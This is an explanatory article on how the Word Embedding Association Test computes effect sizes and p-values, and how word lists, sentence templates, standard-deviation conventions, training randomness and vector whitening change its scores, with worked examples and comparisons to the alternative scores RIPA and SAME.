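# How word choice, sentence templates and training randomness change word-embedding association test scores

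## How an embedding association test produces a score

An embedding association test measures how strongly a language model links one group of words with another, for instance science words with male words. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the test compares those lists. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted the best-known version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), from a reaction-time experiment in psychology. Researchers have since used WEAT to look for stereotypes in models and in the text the models were trained on.

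The test produces an effect size, d, usually reported with a p-value. Both can change if an analyst chooses different words, puts them in different sentences or retrains the model from another random start. The new d may be larger or smaller, or have the opposite sign. Understanding experiments that measure how often this happens requires some knowledge of how d is calculated.

### Word vectors and cosine similarity

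A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word in a model. Training methods such as word2vec and GloVe compute these vectors from the words that appear near each word in text, so words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. The vectors are shorter and denser than those of the simplest scheme, which gives each word its own slot in a very long list, with a 1 in that slot and 0 everywhere else. In that scheme all words are equally far apart, so "Berlin" is no nearer to "Paris" than to "cat".

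GloVe matters most here because the main 2017 results rest on it. It begins with a table of counts n(i, j), which record how often word j occurs near word i. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, write out what happens next. Each word i gets a vector w_i, each neighbour j gets a context vector u_j, and training adjusts these numbers, along with two offsets b_i and c_j, to bring

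w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j

as close as possible to the logarithm of n(i, j), with extra weight on common pairs. Nobody tells the procedure about gender or pleasantness. Associations of that sort enter through the counts, plus whatever the random starting values contribute.

To compare two vectors, the test takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so only direction matters. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0 and opposite vectors score −1. *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT)*, a tutorial from the German social-science institute GESIS, first calculates the score for two sentences represented as vectors. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Paris is the capital of France" have six words each and four in common, so their cosine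 is 4 / (√6 × √6), or 0.67. The tutorial then trains a tiny GloVe model on ten similarly short texts, which gives a cosine of 0.89 between "Berlin" and "Paris" and 0.43 between "Berlin" and "cat".

GloVe and word2vec produce static embeddings, in which each word has the same vector in every sentence. If the model ignores capitals, the first name Will and the verb "will" share a vector, and a word with several meanings gets a vector that blends them. For this reason, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) call comparisons between single words "noisy" in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the 2017 paper, and use a small set of words for each concept instead.

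Newer models such as BERT produce contextual embeddings, which means they compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. "Bank" gets one vector in a sentence about a river and another in one about a loan. Testing such a model therefore requires sentences. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT, 2019) puts each word into short fixed templates such as "This is a [word]", while the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT, 2021) samples natural sentences and pools the results of many tests. Both still use the WEAT formula.

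### From four word lists to an effect size

WEAT uses four lists of words. Lists X and Y hold the target words, which the test compares. In one of the 2017 tests, X has eight mathematics words (such as "algebra", "geometry" and "calculus") and Y has eight arts words (such as "poetry", "dance" and "sculpture"). Lists A and B hold the attribute words that define the association, in this case eight male words (such as "man", "he" and "son") and eight female words (such as "woman", "she" and "daughter").

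The calculation starts with one target word at a time. Its association score is its average cosine with the words in A, minus its average cosine with the words in B:

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

If "algebra" had an average cosine of 0.30 with the male words (A) and 0.20 with the female words (B), its score would be 0.10. A positive score means a word is closer to A, and a negative score means it is closer to B.

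Next comes the test statistic, which adds up the scores on each side and subtracts:

S = sum of s(x) over X − sum of s(y) over Y

S grows with the number of words, so Caliskan and colleagues also define an effect size. It uses means in place of sums and divides by the spread of the scores across all the target words together:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y

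The formula resembles that of Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size in psychology for which 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large. According to a footnote in the 2016 draft, the test's d can be at most 2.0.

In an invented example with two target words per side, the words in X score 0.10 and 0.08, and those in Y score 0.02 and 0.00. The means are 0.09 and 0.01, so the numerator is 0.08, and S is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16. The mean of all four scores is 0.05. The deviations from it are 0.05, 0.03, −0.03 and −0.05, and their squares add up to 0.0068.

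The analyst must then choose between two versions of the standard deviation. The population version divides 0.0068 by 4, the number of words, and takes the square root, which gives 0.0412 and a d of 1.94. The sample version divides by 3, one fewer than the number of words, which gives 0.0476 and a d of 1.68. The population version therefore produces an effect size about 15% larger from the same four scores.

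Caliskan and colleagues write only "std-dev" in their formula, without specifying the sample or population standard deviation. Brunet and colleagues specify the sample version. Chan's R package *Speedy Word Embedding Association Test*, known as sweater, also uses it when the two target lists have the same length. The Python library WEFE and Fair Embedding Engine (*Source code for fee.metrics.weat*) use the population version, which gives a score about 3% higher with eight words in each target list and 1% higher with 25. When GESIS runs the mathematics and arts test through sweater on the original GloVe vectors, it gets a d of 1.055, which matches the 1.06 in the 2017 paper. The population version would have given 1.09.

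### The permutation test

An effect size alone leaves open whether a gap between two handfuls of words could be an accident of who landed on which list. WEAT handles this with a permutation test. It pools the target words, deals them out again into two lists of equal size, recomputes S for the new lists, and repeats. The one-sided p-value is the proportion of splits in which the new S exceeds the original. The attribute lists stay as they were. (The prose of the 2017 paper speaks of permuting "the attribute words", a phrase that the WEFE documentation repeats, but the formula in both places splits the targets, and WEFE's code does too.)

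With two words a side there are six ways to deal. For the invented scores they are:

| Scores dealt to X | Scores dealt to Y | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.08 (the original) | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.10, 0.02 | 0.08, 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.10, 0.00 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.08, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.08, 0.00 | 0.10, 0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.02, 0.00 | 0.10, 0.08 | −0.16 |

No split scores higher than the original. The formula counts only splits with strictly greater scores, so it gives p = 0, which is implausibly certain for a test on four words. The more cautious convention counts the original split as one of the possible outcomes, which makes p one in six, or 0.17. Under that convention, this example could never reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however far apart the scores were.

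The number of target words puts a floor under p. For n words a side, the number of equal splits is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n:

| Target words per side | Equal splits | Smallest p, counting the original split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0011 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 |
| 25 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

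A test needs at least four words a side before p can fall below 0.05. With eight words a side, the most common size in the 2017 paper, p can fall well below that, and a computer can check all 12,870 splits. With 25 a side there are too many splits to check, so programs draw them at random. This sets a second lower limit on the p-value a test can report. If a program draws 10,000 random splits and none scores above the original, the result shows only that p is somewhere near or below 1 in 10,000.

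Caliskan and colleagues reported p-values as small as 10⁻⁸. May and colleagues explain how in the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), the paper that introduced SEAT. The 2017 code drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal (bell-shaped) curve to the resulting values of S, and calculated p from the tail of the curve. Counting alone would have stopped at about 10⁻⁵. Smaller values are extrapolations that depend on the normal curve still being accurate far out in the tail, where no draw landed.

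Current software calculates p differently. WEFE adds one to both the count and the number of draws, so its p can never be zero, while Sweater divides the unadjusted count by the number of draws and can return zero. WEFE's published code also picks its reshuffled words with NumPy's random-choice function on default settings, which draws with replacement. One draw may therefore contain "algebra" twice and omit "poetry", which technically makes this a different procedure from the one in the 2017 paper. These differences don't affect d, but two analysts with identical vectors and word lists can get different p-values.

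### What Caliskan and colleagues found in 2017

WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological test that Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. They are much faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of which concepts people associate. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity.

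Caliskan and colleagues also took their words from IAT studies. They chose only IATs that covered general societal attitudes and had published word lists, since some IATs use pictures. This kept them from shaping the lists to suit the result, but they still had to make some decisions. Some African American names from the 1998 study were too rare to have a GloVe vector, so the researchers dropped them and randomly deleted an equal number of European American names, which cut each list from 50 names to 32. Two further tests used names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment, in which otherwise identical résumés received 50% more interview offers when they had European American names.

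For the vectors they downloaded a ready-made GloVe model, which its developers had trained on 840 billion words and other tokens of web text, with 300 numbers per word. The supplement to the paper repeats every test on a word2vec model of about 100 billion tokens of Google News. The results were as follows (p-values rounded up, as in the paper):

| Target lists | Attribute lists | Words per target / attribute list | d in the IAT | d, GloVe | p, GloVe | d, word2vec |
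|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 / 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 / 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names (1998 list) | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 / 25 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.58 |
| The same groups (résumé names) | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 / 25 | – | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.24 |
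| The same groups (résumé names) | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 / 8 | – | 1.28 | 10⁻³ | 0.72 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 / 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female words | 8 / 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female words | 8 / 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 / 7 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 10⁻² | 1.30 |
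| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 / 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² | −0.08 |

List sizes are those for GloVe; the word2vec model had vectors for all 18 résumé names in each group.

With GloVe, all ten tests came out in the expected direction with d above 1, which supports the claim by Caliskan and colleagues that they replicated every stereotype they tested. The word2vec results are less consistent. Seven of the ten effects are close to their GloVe counterparts or at least remain large. The effect disappears in the test on young and old people's names (d = −0.08, p = 0.57), which the paper attributes to short lists and rare words. The paper describes the other nine effects as large, but two of them, 0.58 and 0.72, are medium by the thresholds it quotes. The three tests that weakened sharply all have people's names as targets, and many of those names are infrequent in news text.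 The career and family test also uses names, but they are common ones such as John and Amy, and its effect remained large.

The two résumé rows show how word choice affects the score, because they use the same names and vectors and differ only in their pleasant and unpleasant words. Replacing the longer lists from 1998 with the shorter revised lists lowers d from 1.50 to 1.28 on GloVe and from 1.24 to 0.72 on word2vec. The direction of the association stays the same, but its size changes considerably, falling by nearly half on word2vec.

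Caliskan and colleagues warn against reading the IAT and WEAT columns as one scale. An IAT effect size describes variation among people, whereas the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, and one set of vectors pools the writing of everyone in the corpus. Interpreting a p-value computed over words is a separate problem. The IAT itself is also disputed. In *Implicit association tests*, Hogenboom and colleagues (2023) count 4,473 IAT studies by August 2023 and cite published concerns about the test, including that people who take it twice often get rather different scores.

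### A recruitment study from 2026

The test is still in regular use ten years after the first draft. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) lists applications to clinical notes, legal opinions and two centuries of social stereotypes, along with versions of the test for images, speech and generated video.

One recent case comes from hiring. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 40 artificial job postings with the help of a language model. Twenty used "agentic" wording (competitive, decisive) and 20 used "communal" wording (collaborative, supportive). These postings served as the target lists, so each "word" in the formula was in fact a whole job title or a whole description. The attributes were eight male and eight female words from the 2017 paper. The two researchers ran the test on two embedding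 models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, with 2,000 random permutations and a two-sided p-value, which counts large differences in either direction:

| Embedding model | Text tested | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-embedding | Job titles | 1.42 | 0.0005 |
| Gemma-embedding | Full descriptions | 1.01 | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3-embedding | Job titles | 1.45 | 0.0005 |
| Qwen3-embedding | Full descriptions | 1.45 | 0.0005 |

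In every case, the agentic postings lie closer to the male words, relative to the female ones, than the communal postings do. The three p-values are all 0.0005, probably because no random split matched the original. That p-value is the lowest that 2,000 draws can produce under the add-one rule (1/2,001). There are about 138 billion equal splits of 40 postings, so 2,000 draws are too few to distinguish a rare result from an extremely rare one.

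Kitahara and Yamaguchi present the scores as support for a separate finding that chat models acting as recruiters recommended agentic jobs less strongly to women. They note that the embedding models are not the chat models from that experiment, which makes the evidence indirect. The choice between title and full description changed d from 1.42 to 1.01 on Gemma and made no difference on Qwen3.

### Choices that come before the score

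The formula takes vectors as given, so much of what determines d happens before anyone computes a cosine, starting with the choice of words. Even the 2017 paper uses two lists of male words, because it followed two different psychology studies. The mathematics test includes "man" and "boy", the science test includes "uncle" and "grandfather", and the lists share five of their eight words. An analyst with a new question, such as one about job postings or clinical notes, often has no published list to use and must write one.

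For a contextual model, the analyst also chooses the sentences and which of the model's vectors to use. BERT's base version produces a vector for each word at each of its twelve layers, and it splits rare words into pieces that each have their own vector. Ono and colleagues used the last layer, averaged the vectors of each word's pieces, and took up to 20 sentences per word from a collection of Wikipedia articles, though other settings would also have been reasonable. Models with the same name can also differ. Their "GloVe" has 100 numbers per word and was trained on 6 billion tokens, while the one in the 2017 paper has 300 numbers per word and was trained on 840 billion. When they rescaled all the vectors before the test so that no direction dominated the cosines, over 30% of their 70 combinations of model and test changed between significant and non-significant, some in each direction.

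Analysts rarely notice that they make a last choice, which training run to use. Training starts from random numbers and often goes through the text in random order, so two runs on the same corpus produce different vectors. Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made vectors to limit their own choices, a sensible precaution against bias on their part. But each column of their results therefore comes from a single training run, so it cannot show how much d would vary across runs.

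A seed word is any word that the analyst puts on a target or attribute list, such as "algebra" or "she". A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the data. The analyst can change a seed word and test the same model again, but to see the effect of a different random seed, the analyst has to train another model and test it with the original word lists.

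## What the formula itself makes sensitive: proofs and algebra

Some changes in a score follow from the formula for d, whatever the model. They are easiest to see in the invented example with two words in each target set, where d is 1.94. The first row below repeats that example, and the other rows change its association scores.

| Scores in X | Scores in Y | Gap between means | Standard deviation | d |
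|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.041 | 1.94 |
| 0.010, 0.008 | 0.002, 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.0041 | 1.94 |
| 0.60, 0.58 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.041 | 1.94 |
| 0.30, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.119 | 1.51 |
| 0.10, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.30 | −0.07 | 0.105 | −0.67 |

Dividing every score by ten leaves d at 1.94, because the gap and the standard deviation shrink together. Adding 0.50 to every score also leaves d at 1.94, although all four words are now much closer to list A than to list B. So a positive d for science and arts words doesn't mean the arts words are closer to the female words than to the male words, since they may be closer to the male words too, but by less than the science words are.

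In the fourth row, one X word moves further in the expected direction. The gap more than doubles, but d falls to 1.51 because the outlying word raises the standard deviation by a larger factor. In the last row, one Y word moves from 0.00 to 0.30 and d changes sign.

### Why d lies between −2 and 2

When the two target lists are equally long, the variance of all the scores together (the square of the standard deviation) splits into two parts:

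variance over X and Y = v + g²/4

Here g is the gap between the two means, and v is the average of the variance within X and the variance within Y. The effect size is therefore

d = g / √(v + g²/4)

In the example, v is 0.0001 and g²/4 is 0.0016. Their sum is 0.0017, and its square root is 0.041, as before. If all the words on each list had the same score, v would be zero, the denominator would be half the gap, and d would be exactly 2 or −2. Any variation within the lists brings d closer to zero.

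So d depends only on the ratio of the gap to √v, the typical spread within a list. When the gap equals that spread, d is 0.89. Gaps of two, four and eight times the spread give 1.41, 1.79 and 1.94. Cohen's d, which divides by the spread within groups alone, has no such ceiling. The two measures nearly agree for small effects, but near the top of the WEAT scale, doubling the ratio can raise d only modestly.

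These figures use the population standard deviation. With the sample standard deviation, the maximum is lower, at 1.73 for four target words in total, 1.94 for 16 and 1.98 for 50. Caliskan and colleagues reported a d of 1.89 for career and family words on word2vec, which is close to the maximum for the sample version.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) prove the bound another way in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*. They express each score as a number of standard deviations from the overall mean and write d as 2/m times the sum of those values over the m words in X. The sum is at most m, and it reaches m only when all the X words share one score and all the Y words share another. In their discussion, they add that the two scores must be equal and opposite, but their lemma doesn't require this (0.09 and 0.01 would work). They also write that the gap between the means has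 no effect on d, which is true only when v is zero. If the words on a list differ at all, a larger gap with the same spread gives a larger d.

### Lists that separate perfectly can still score low

*Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024), a paper on editing the weights of language models, calls the effect size, d, "a measure of separation between the association distributions". This is a better description than "strength of bias", but d can be small even when every X word scores higher than every Y word. In that case, d is lowest when one word is far from all the others and the rest have almost the same score. With m words a side, the minimum is 2/√(2m − 1), which is 1.15 for two words, 0.52 for eight and 0.29 for 25. By the usual thresholds, 0.52 is a medium effect and 0.29 a small one.

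The problem also occurs in real models. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, scored stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The two groups were clearly apart with a smaller selection of job titles and almost separated with a larger one, yet d was higher for the larger selection. In GPT, where the two groups had similar scores, d was low. Large differences in d may therefore still be informative, but ranking two high values can give the wrong order.

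A more dramatic example in the 2021 paper should be treated with caution. On BERT vectors, comparing "footballer" and "bishop" with "hairdresser" and "sociologist" gave a d of 1.73. Schröder and colleagues then replaced "bishop" with "lawmaker" and "sociologist" with "nurse", which they describe as more strongly stereotyped jobs by their individual scores, and report that d fell to 0.00002. The formula can't produce that value if the jobs score as described. When both words in one list score higher than both words in the other, d is at least 1.15, or 1.00 with the sample standard deviation, so there must be a mistake in the scores, the lists or the calculation.

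### How the attribute words enter the score

The 2024 paper also rewrites the association score in a form that shows what the attribute lists contribute. Scale every attribute vector to length 1, then let â be the average of the vectors in A and b̂ the average of those in B. The score of a word w becomes

s(w) = cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

The first factor measures how closely w aligns with the direction from the average B word to the average A word. The second factor, the distance between the two averages, is the same for every target word, so dividing by the standard deviation to get d cancels it. The attribute words therefore affect d only through that direction, however many the analyst picks.

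Swapping an attribute word can change scores most when the two attribute lists have nearly the same average vector. Replacing one of eight words in A moves â by an eighth of the difference between the old and new vectors. If that shift has length 0.05 and â and b̂ were 1.0 apart, the direction of â − b̂ turns by at most 3 degrees. If they were only 0.1 apart, it can turn by 30 degrees, and any target word's score may change a lot.

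Schröder and colleagues measured this distance in ten language models, using 25 pairs of gendered words. The values ranged from 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 for XLNet. The XLNet value can't be correct for the formula above, because two averages of vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. Perhaps the vectors kept their original lengths in that calculation. The other nine models ranged from 0.198 to 1.123, which is still more than a fivefold difference. An individual score of 0.10 would be over half the maximum for DistilRoBERTa, but less than a tenth of the maximum for the model with a distance of 1.123.

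### The 2019 propositions about single-word lists

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved two results about tests with very short lists. One concerns the frequency of attribute words. Suppose A contains only the word a, and B only the word b. They call a target word w unbiased if it has the same value for a as for b in the table of co-occurrence statistics that the model approximates. For GloVe, the table holds logarithms of counts. For skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), a standard way to train word2vec, it holds a shifted version of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict.

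If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, an unbiased word has the same dot product with a as with b, under the paper's assumptions about the geometry of the vectors. But a cosine also depends on the lengths by which it divides. Earlier work had found that the squared length of a word's vector is a linear function of the logarithm of its frequency. Words with different frequencies therefore have vectors of different lengths, and equal dot products become unequal cosines. For example, if w has length 2 and a dot product of 2 with both words, and a and b have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.25 and 0.20. The word gets a score of 0.05 when it should get zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that an unbiased word scores zero only if a and b are equally frequent in the corpus. (The proof overlooks one exception: a shared dot product of zero makes both cosines zero at any frequency.)

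The scale invariance of d makes this worse. In the example, every unbiased word has a cosine with b that is 80% of its cosine with a, so its score is 20% of its cosine with a. That 20% cancels when d divides by the standard deviation. The result depends on whether the X words or the Y words are closer to a in general, and a 1% length mismatch would produce as large a d as a 20% mismatch. In real vectors, noise and actual associations would probably outweigh a 1% mismatch.

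The proposition doesn't show how large the distortion is in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect it to go unnoticed in most gender tests, because paired words such as "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common in most corpora. The words in pleasant and unpleasant lists don't form natural pairs like these.

The other proposition cuts the target lists to one word each as well. The standard deviation of two scores is half the distance between them, so d is always 2 or −2, however close the two scores are. (The sample version always gives 1.41 or −1.41.) Ethayarajh and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of ordinary nouns:

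| Target words | Attribute words (A, B) | S | d | p | Their reading of the first target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more male |
| door, curtain | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more male |
| dog, cat | actress, actor | −0.075 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
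| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more female |

"Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", and more female when they are "woman" and "man". A third pair of targets, "bowtie" and "corsage", reverses in the same way, though there the attribute words ("girly" and "masculine") aren't natural opposites. The table also shows how much information d loses, since an S of 0.001 gets the same effect size as an S of 0.071.

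With only two possible splits, p is 0 whenever S is positive and 0.5 whenever it is negative, so it gives no information beyond the sign of S. The "inconclusive" rows in fact put "door" and "dog" on the male side, which agrees with the rows above them. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the associations with p = 0 highly significant, but under the more cautious convention they would have a p of 0.5.

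The reversals are real, but they come from an extreme case. Ethayarajh and colleagues say they chose the attribute words to produce them, so the table can't show how often two reasonable lists of eight words would disagree. The table also only partly supports their claim that WEAT "systematically" overestimates bias. With one target word per side, d is always at its maximum, but with longer lists it can take any value in its range, and the frequency mismatch can push a score in either direction.

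### Formal criteria for a bias score

Schröder and colleagues tried in 2021 to define what a score must do before anyone can use it to measure an amount of bias. They proposed two main criteria, which they kept in the 2024 paper:

- **Magnitude-comparable**: for a given number of target words, the highest and lowest possible scores are the same whatever the attribute lists.
- **Unbiased-trustworthy**: the score takes its "no bias" value when every target word is equally close to all the attribute lists, and only then.

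The association score s of a single word fails the first criterion because its maximum, ‖â − b̂‖, varies with the lists and the model. It meets the second because it is zero exactly when the word is equally close to both lists. The effect size d meets the first criterion, since its limits are always −2 and 2, but fails the second, since it can be zero when individual words are far from neutral.

Four target words are enough to prove that d can be zero even when most of the words are closer to A. If X contains the words that score 0.10 and 0.00 and Y contains those that score 0.08 and 0.02, three of the four words are closer to A, but both means are 0.05, so d is zero. The same scores gave a d of 1.94 when the analyst sorted the words differently. If all the target words have the same score, d is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined, even in a model where every word is perfectly neutral.

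The 2021 paper describes the failure in terms of two kinds of bias. A skew is an average lean across the target words, as when job titles in general are closer to male words. A stereotype is a difference between target words, as when "engineer" is closer to male words than "nurse" is. The effect size can't detect a skew, because adding the same amount to every score leaves d unchanged. The paper's guarantee that d will detect a stereotype holds only when the analyst has sorted the words so that every X word scores above every Y word, or the reverse.

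How serious this is depends on the question. Caliskan and colleagues asked whether two groups of words differ in their associations, and a d of zero is a reasonable answer when the group averages are equal. It becomes misleading when someone reads it as proof that a model is unbiased or that a method for removing bias has worked. Schröder and colleagues accept a high d with a low p-value as evidence of a stereotype, but not a low d as evidence that there is none. They also advise against using d to compare how biased different models are, even though it passes their comparability test. It passes because it divides by the spread of the scores, but this also removes the information about magnitude needed to compare models.

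### RIPA: a score without the normalisation

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement called the relational inner product association (RIPA). It is the dot product of a word's vector with a vector r of length 1 that represents the relation of interest:

RIPA(w) = w · r

For a single pair of attribute words, r is (a − b)/‖a − b‖. For several pairs, r is the first principal component of their difference vectors, the direction that captures the most of their variation.

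For SGNS vectors that reproduce the co-occurrence table exactly, the score for a single pair works out as

RIPA(w) = k × log( p(w|a) / p(w|b) )

where p(w|a) is the probability of finding w near a, and k depends on the model and the word pair. If w is equally likely to appear near both words, the score is zero, however common a and b are. This removes the frequency problem. RIPA also doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so a weak association gets a low score. There is no p-value, because in the paper's view the reliability of an association depends on how often the words occur together in the corpus, which the vectors alone don't reveal.

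A score that keeps its magnitude allows comparisons that d doesn't. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained SGNS vectors on Wikipedia and used ten gendered pairs to compare each word's gender association in the vectors with its association in the text. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength was almost the same (0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors). For 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse", it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors, and for 164 words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", it rose from 0.231 to 0.522. The figures for the text depend on two constants that the researchers estimated.

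RIPA still depends on the attribute words, since they determine r. The paper argues that the choice makes little difference and that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would have a negligible effect. It assumes that all the pairs have roughly the same difference vector and that the vectors reproduce the table without error, and it doesn't test the swap.

Evidence from BERT suggests that the first assumption can fail badly. Schröder and colleagues examined Direct Bias, an older score that also uses a first principal component, and found that the difference vectors of 25 gendered word pairs had little in common. The principal component mostly followed two unusual pairs, and removing those two gave a direction that represented the other 23 much better. RIPA was designed for models like SGNS and GloVe, so this result doesn't refute it for those models. But anyone using several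 pairs should check whether their difference vectors agree before trusting r.

A word's RIPA score also depends on the length of its vector. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this length informative. Schröder and colleagues reply in their 2021 paper that the length's relevance to fairness is unclear, and that it seems better to give each word equal weight when averaging over many words.

### SAME: a score without opposing target lists

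The replacement that Schröder and colleagues proposed in 2021, Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings (SAME), stays closer to WEAT. It divides the association score by the distance between the two attribute averages, which leaves only the cosine:

b(w) = s(w) / ‖â − b̂‖ = cos(w, â − b̂)

The score for a set of target words W is the average of |b(w)| over the set. It meets both criteria: it is zero only if every word is neutral, because positive and negative associations can't cancel, and its maximum is 1 with any attribute lists. Two companion scores use the signed values of b(w), with the mean measuring skew and the standard deviation measuring stereotype.

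SAME needs only one target list, W, so the analyst doesn't have to divide the target words between X and Y. But the analyst still chooses the words in W, and the attribute lists still determine the direction â − b̂. Adding an attribute word that rotates this direction changes both the SAME and WEAT scores.

To test the scores against known biases, Schröder and colleagues fine-tuned 330 BERT models on sentences about 258 occupations, controlling how often each occupation appeared with a male or female pronoun. On individual words, WEAT's s and SAME had the same correlation with the gender proportions in the training data, about 0.4 on average, because within one model they differ only by a constant. Within groups of five models with the same intended bias, the spread of the word scores varied by a relative difference of 0.150 for s and 0.121 for SAME. Correcting for the attribute distance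 thus removed about a fifth of the variation between models that should have given similar results.

They also recalculated each score on random halves of the occupation list, 100 times per model. The average change, as a fraction of the score's full range, was 0.0397 for WEAT and 0.0016 for SAME. This 25-fold difference may overstate SAME's advantage, because dividing by the full range favours scores that use only a small part of it, as averages of cosines often do. The most stable score (0.0010) was Mean Average Cosine Similarity, which they reject because it responds to neither skew nor stereotype, so stability alone doesn't show that a score measures bias.

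### Anisotropy and the 2026 whitening study

RIPA and SAME use the vectors unchanged, whereas Ono and colleagues kept the WEAT formula and changed the vectors to correct for anisotropy. In an anisotropic model, the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. The average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen vectors is 0.997 in GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, but 0.059 in word2vec.

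Crowding alone need not affect d. If it raised all the cosines by the same amount, the subtraction in s would remove the increase, and if it shrank all the differences in proportion, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the shrinkage. Uneven distortion can make d misleading. When a few directions account for most of the variation between vectors, they also dominate the cosines, and a word's position along them may have little to do with its meaning. If the target lists differ along one of those directions, d can be large for reasons unrelated to meaning, while real differences in other directions barely affect it.

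Whitening evens out the variation. Ono and colleagues took up to 100,000 sample vectors from each model and calculated their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. They then replaced every vector x in the test with

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Whitening centres the vectors, compresses directions with a lot of variation and stretches those with little. Several transformations do this, and the one used, ZCA, changes the original vectors as little as possible. Afterwards, the average cosine between random vectors was 0.04 or less in all seven models.

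Ono and colleagues ran the ten tests from 2017 on each model before and after whitening. The SimCSE models in the table below are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra training that spreads sentence vectors apart. The last two columns are counts from the full results in the paper's appendix.

| Model | Average cosine before | Significance lost | Significance gained | d moved by over 0.5 | d changed sign |
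|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| All 70 combinations | | 12 | 10 | 30 | 12 |

Of the other 48 combinations, 32 were significant both times and 16 were non-significant both times. The paper counts 29 combinations whose significance changed or whose score shifted by more than 0.5, but it leaves out six shifts of that size between two non-significant scores. Including them brings the total to 35, half of all combinations.

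In 11 of the 12 sign changes, at least one of the two scores was not significant in either direction. The exception is the test of musical instruments and weapons on GPT-2, where d went from −0.87 before whitening to 1.05 after. The negative score means that weapons were more strongly associated with pleasant words than instruments were, which is hard to believe of any ordinary collection of English text. Neither static model had a sign change, and the career and family result was particularly stable on both (1.89 to 1.81 on word2vec and 1.72 to 1.63 on GloVe).

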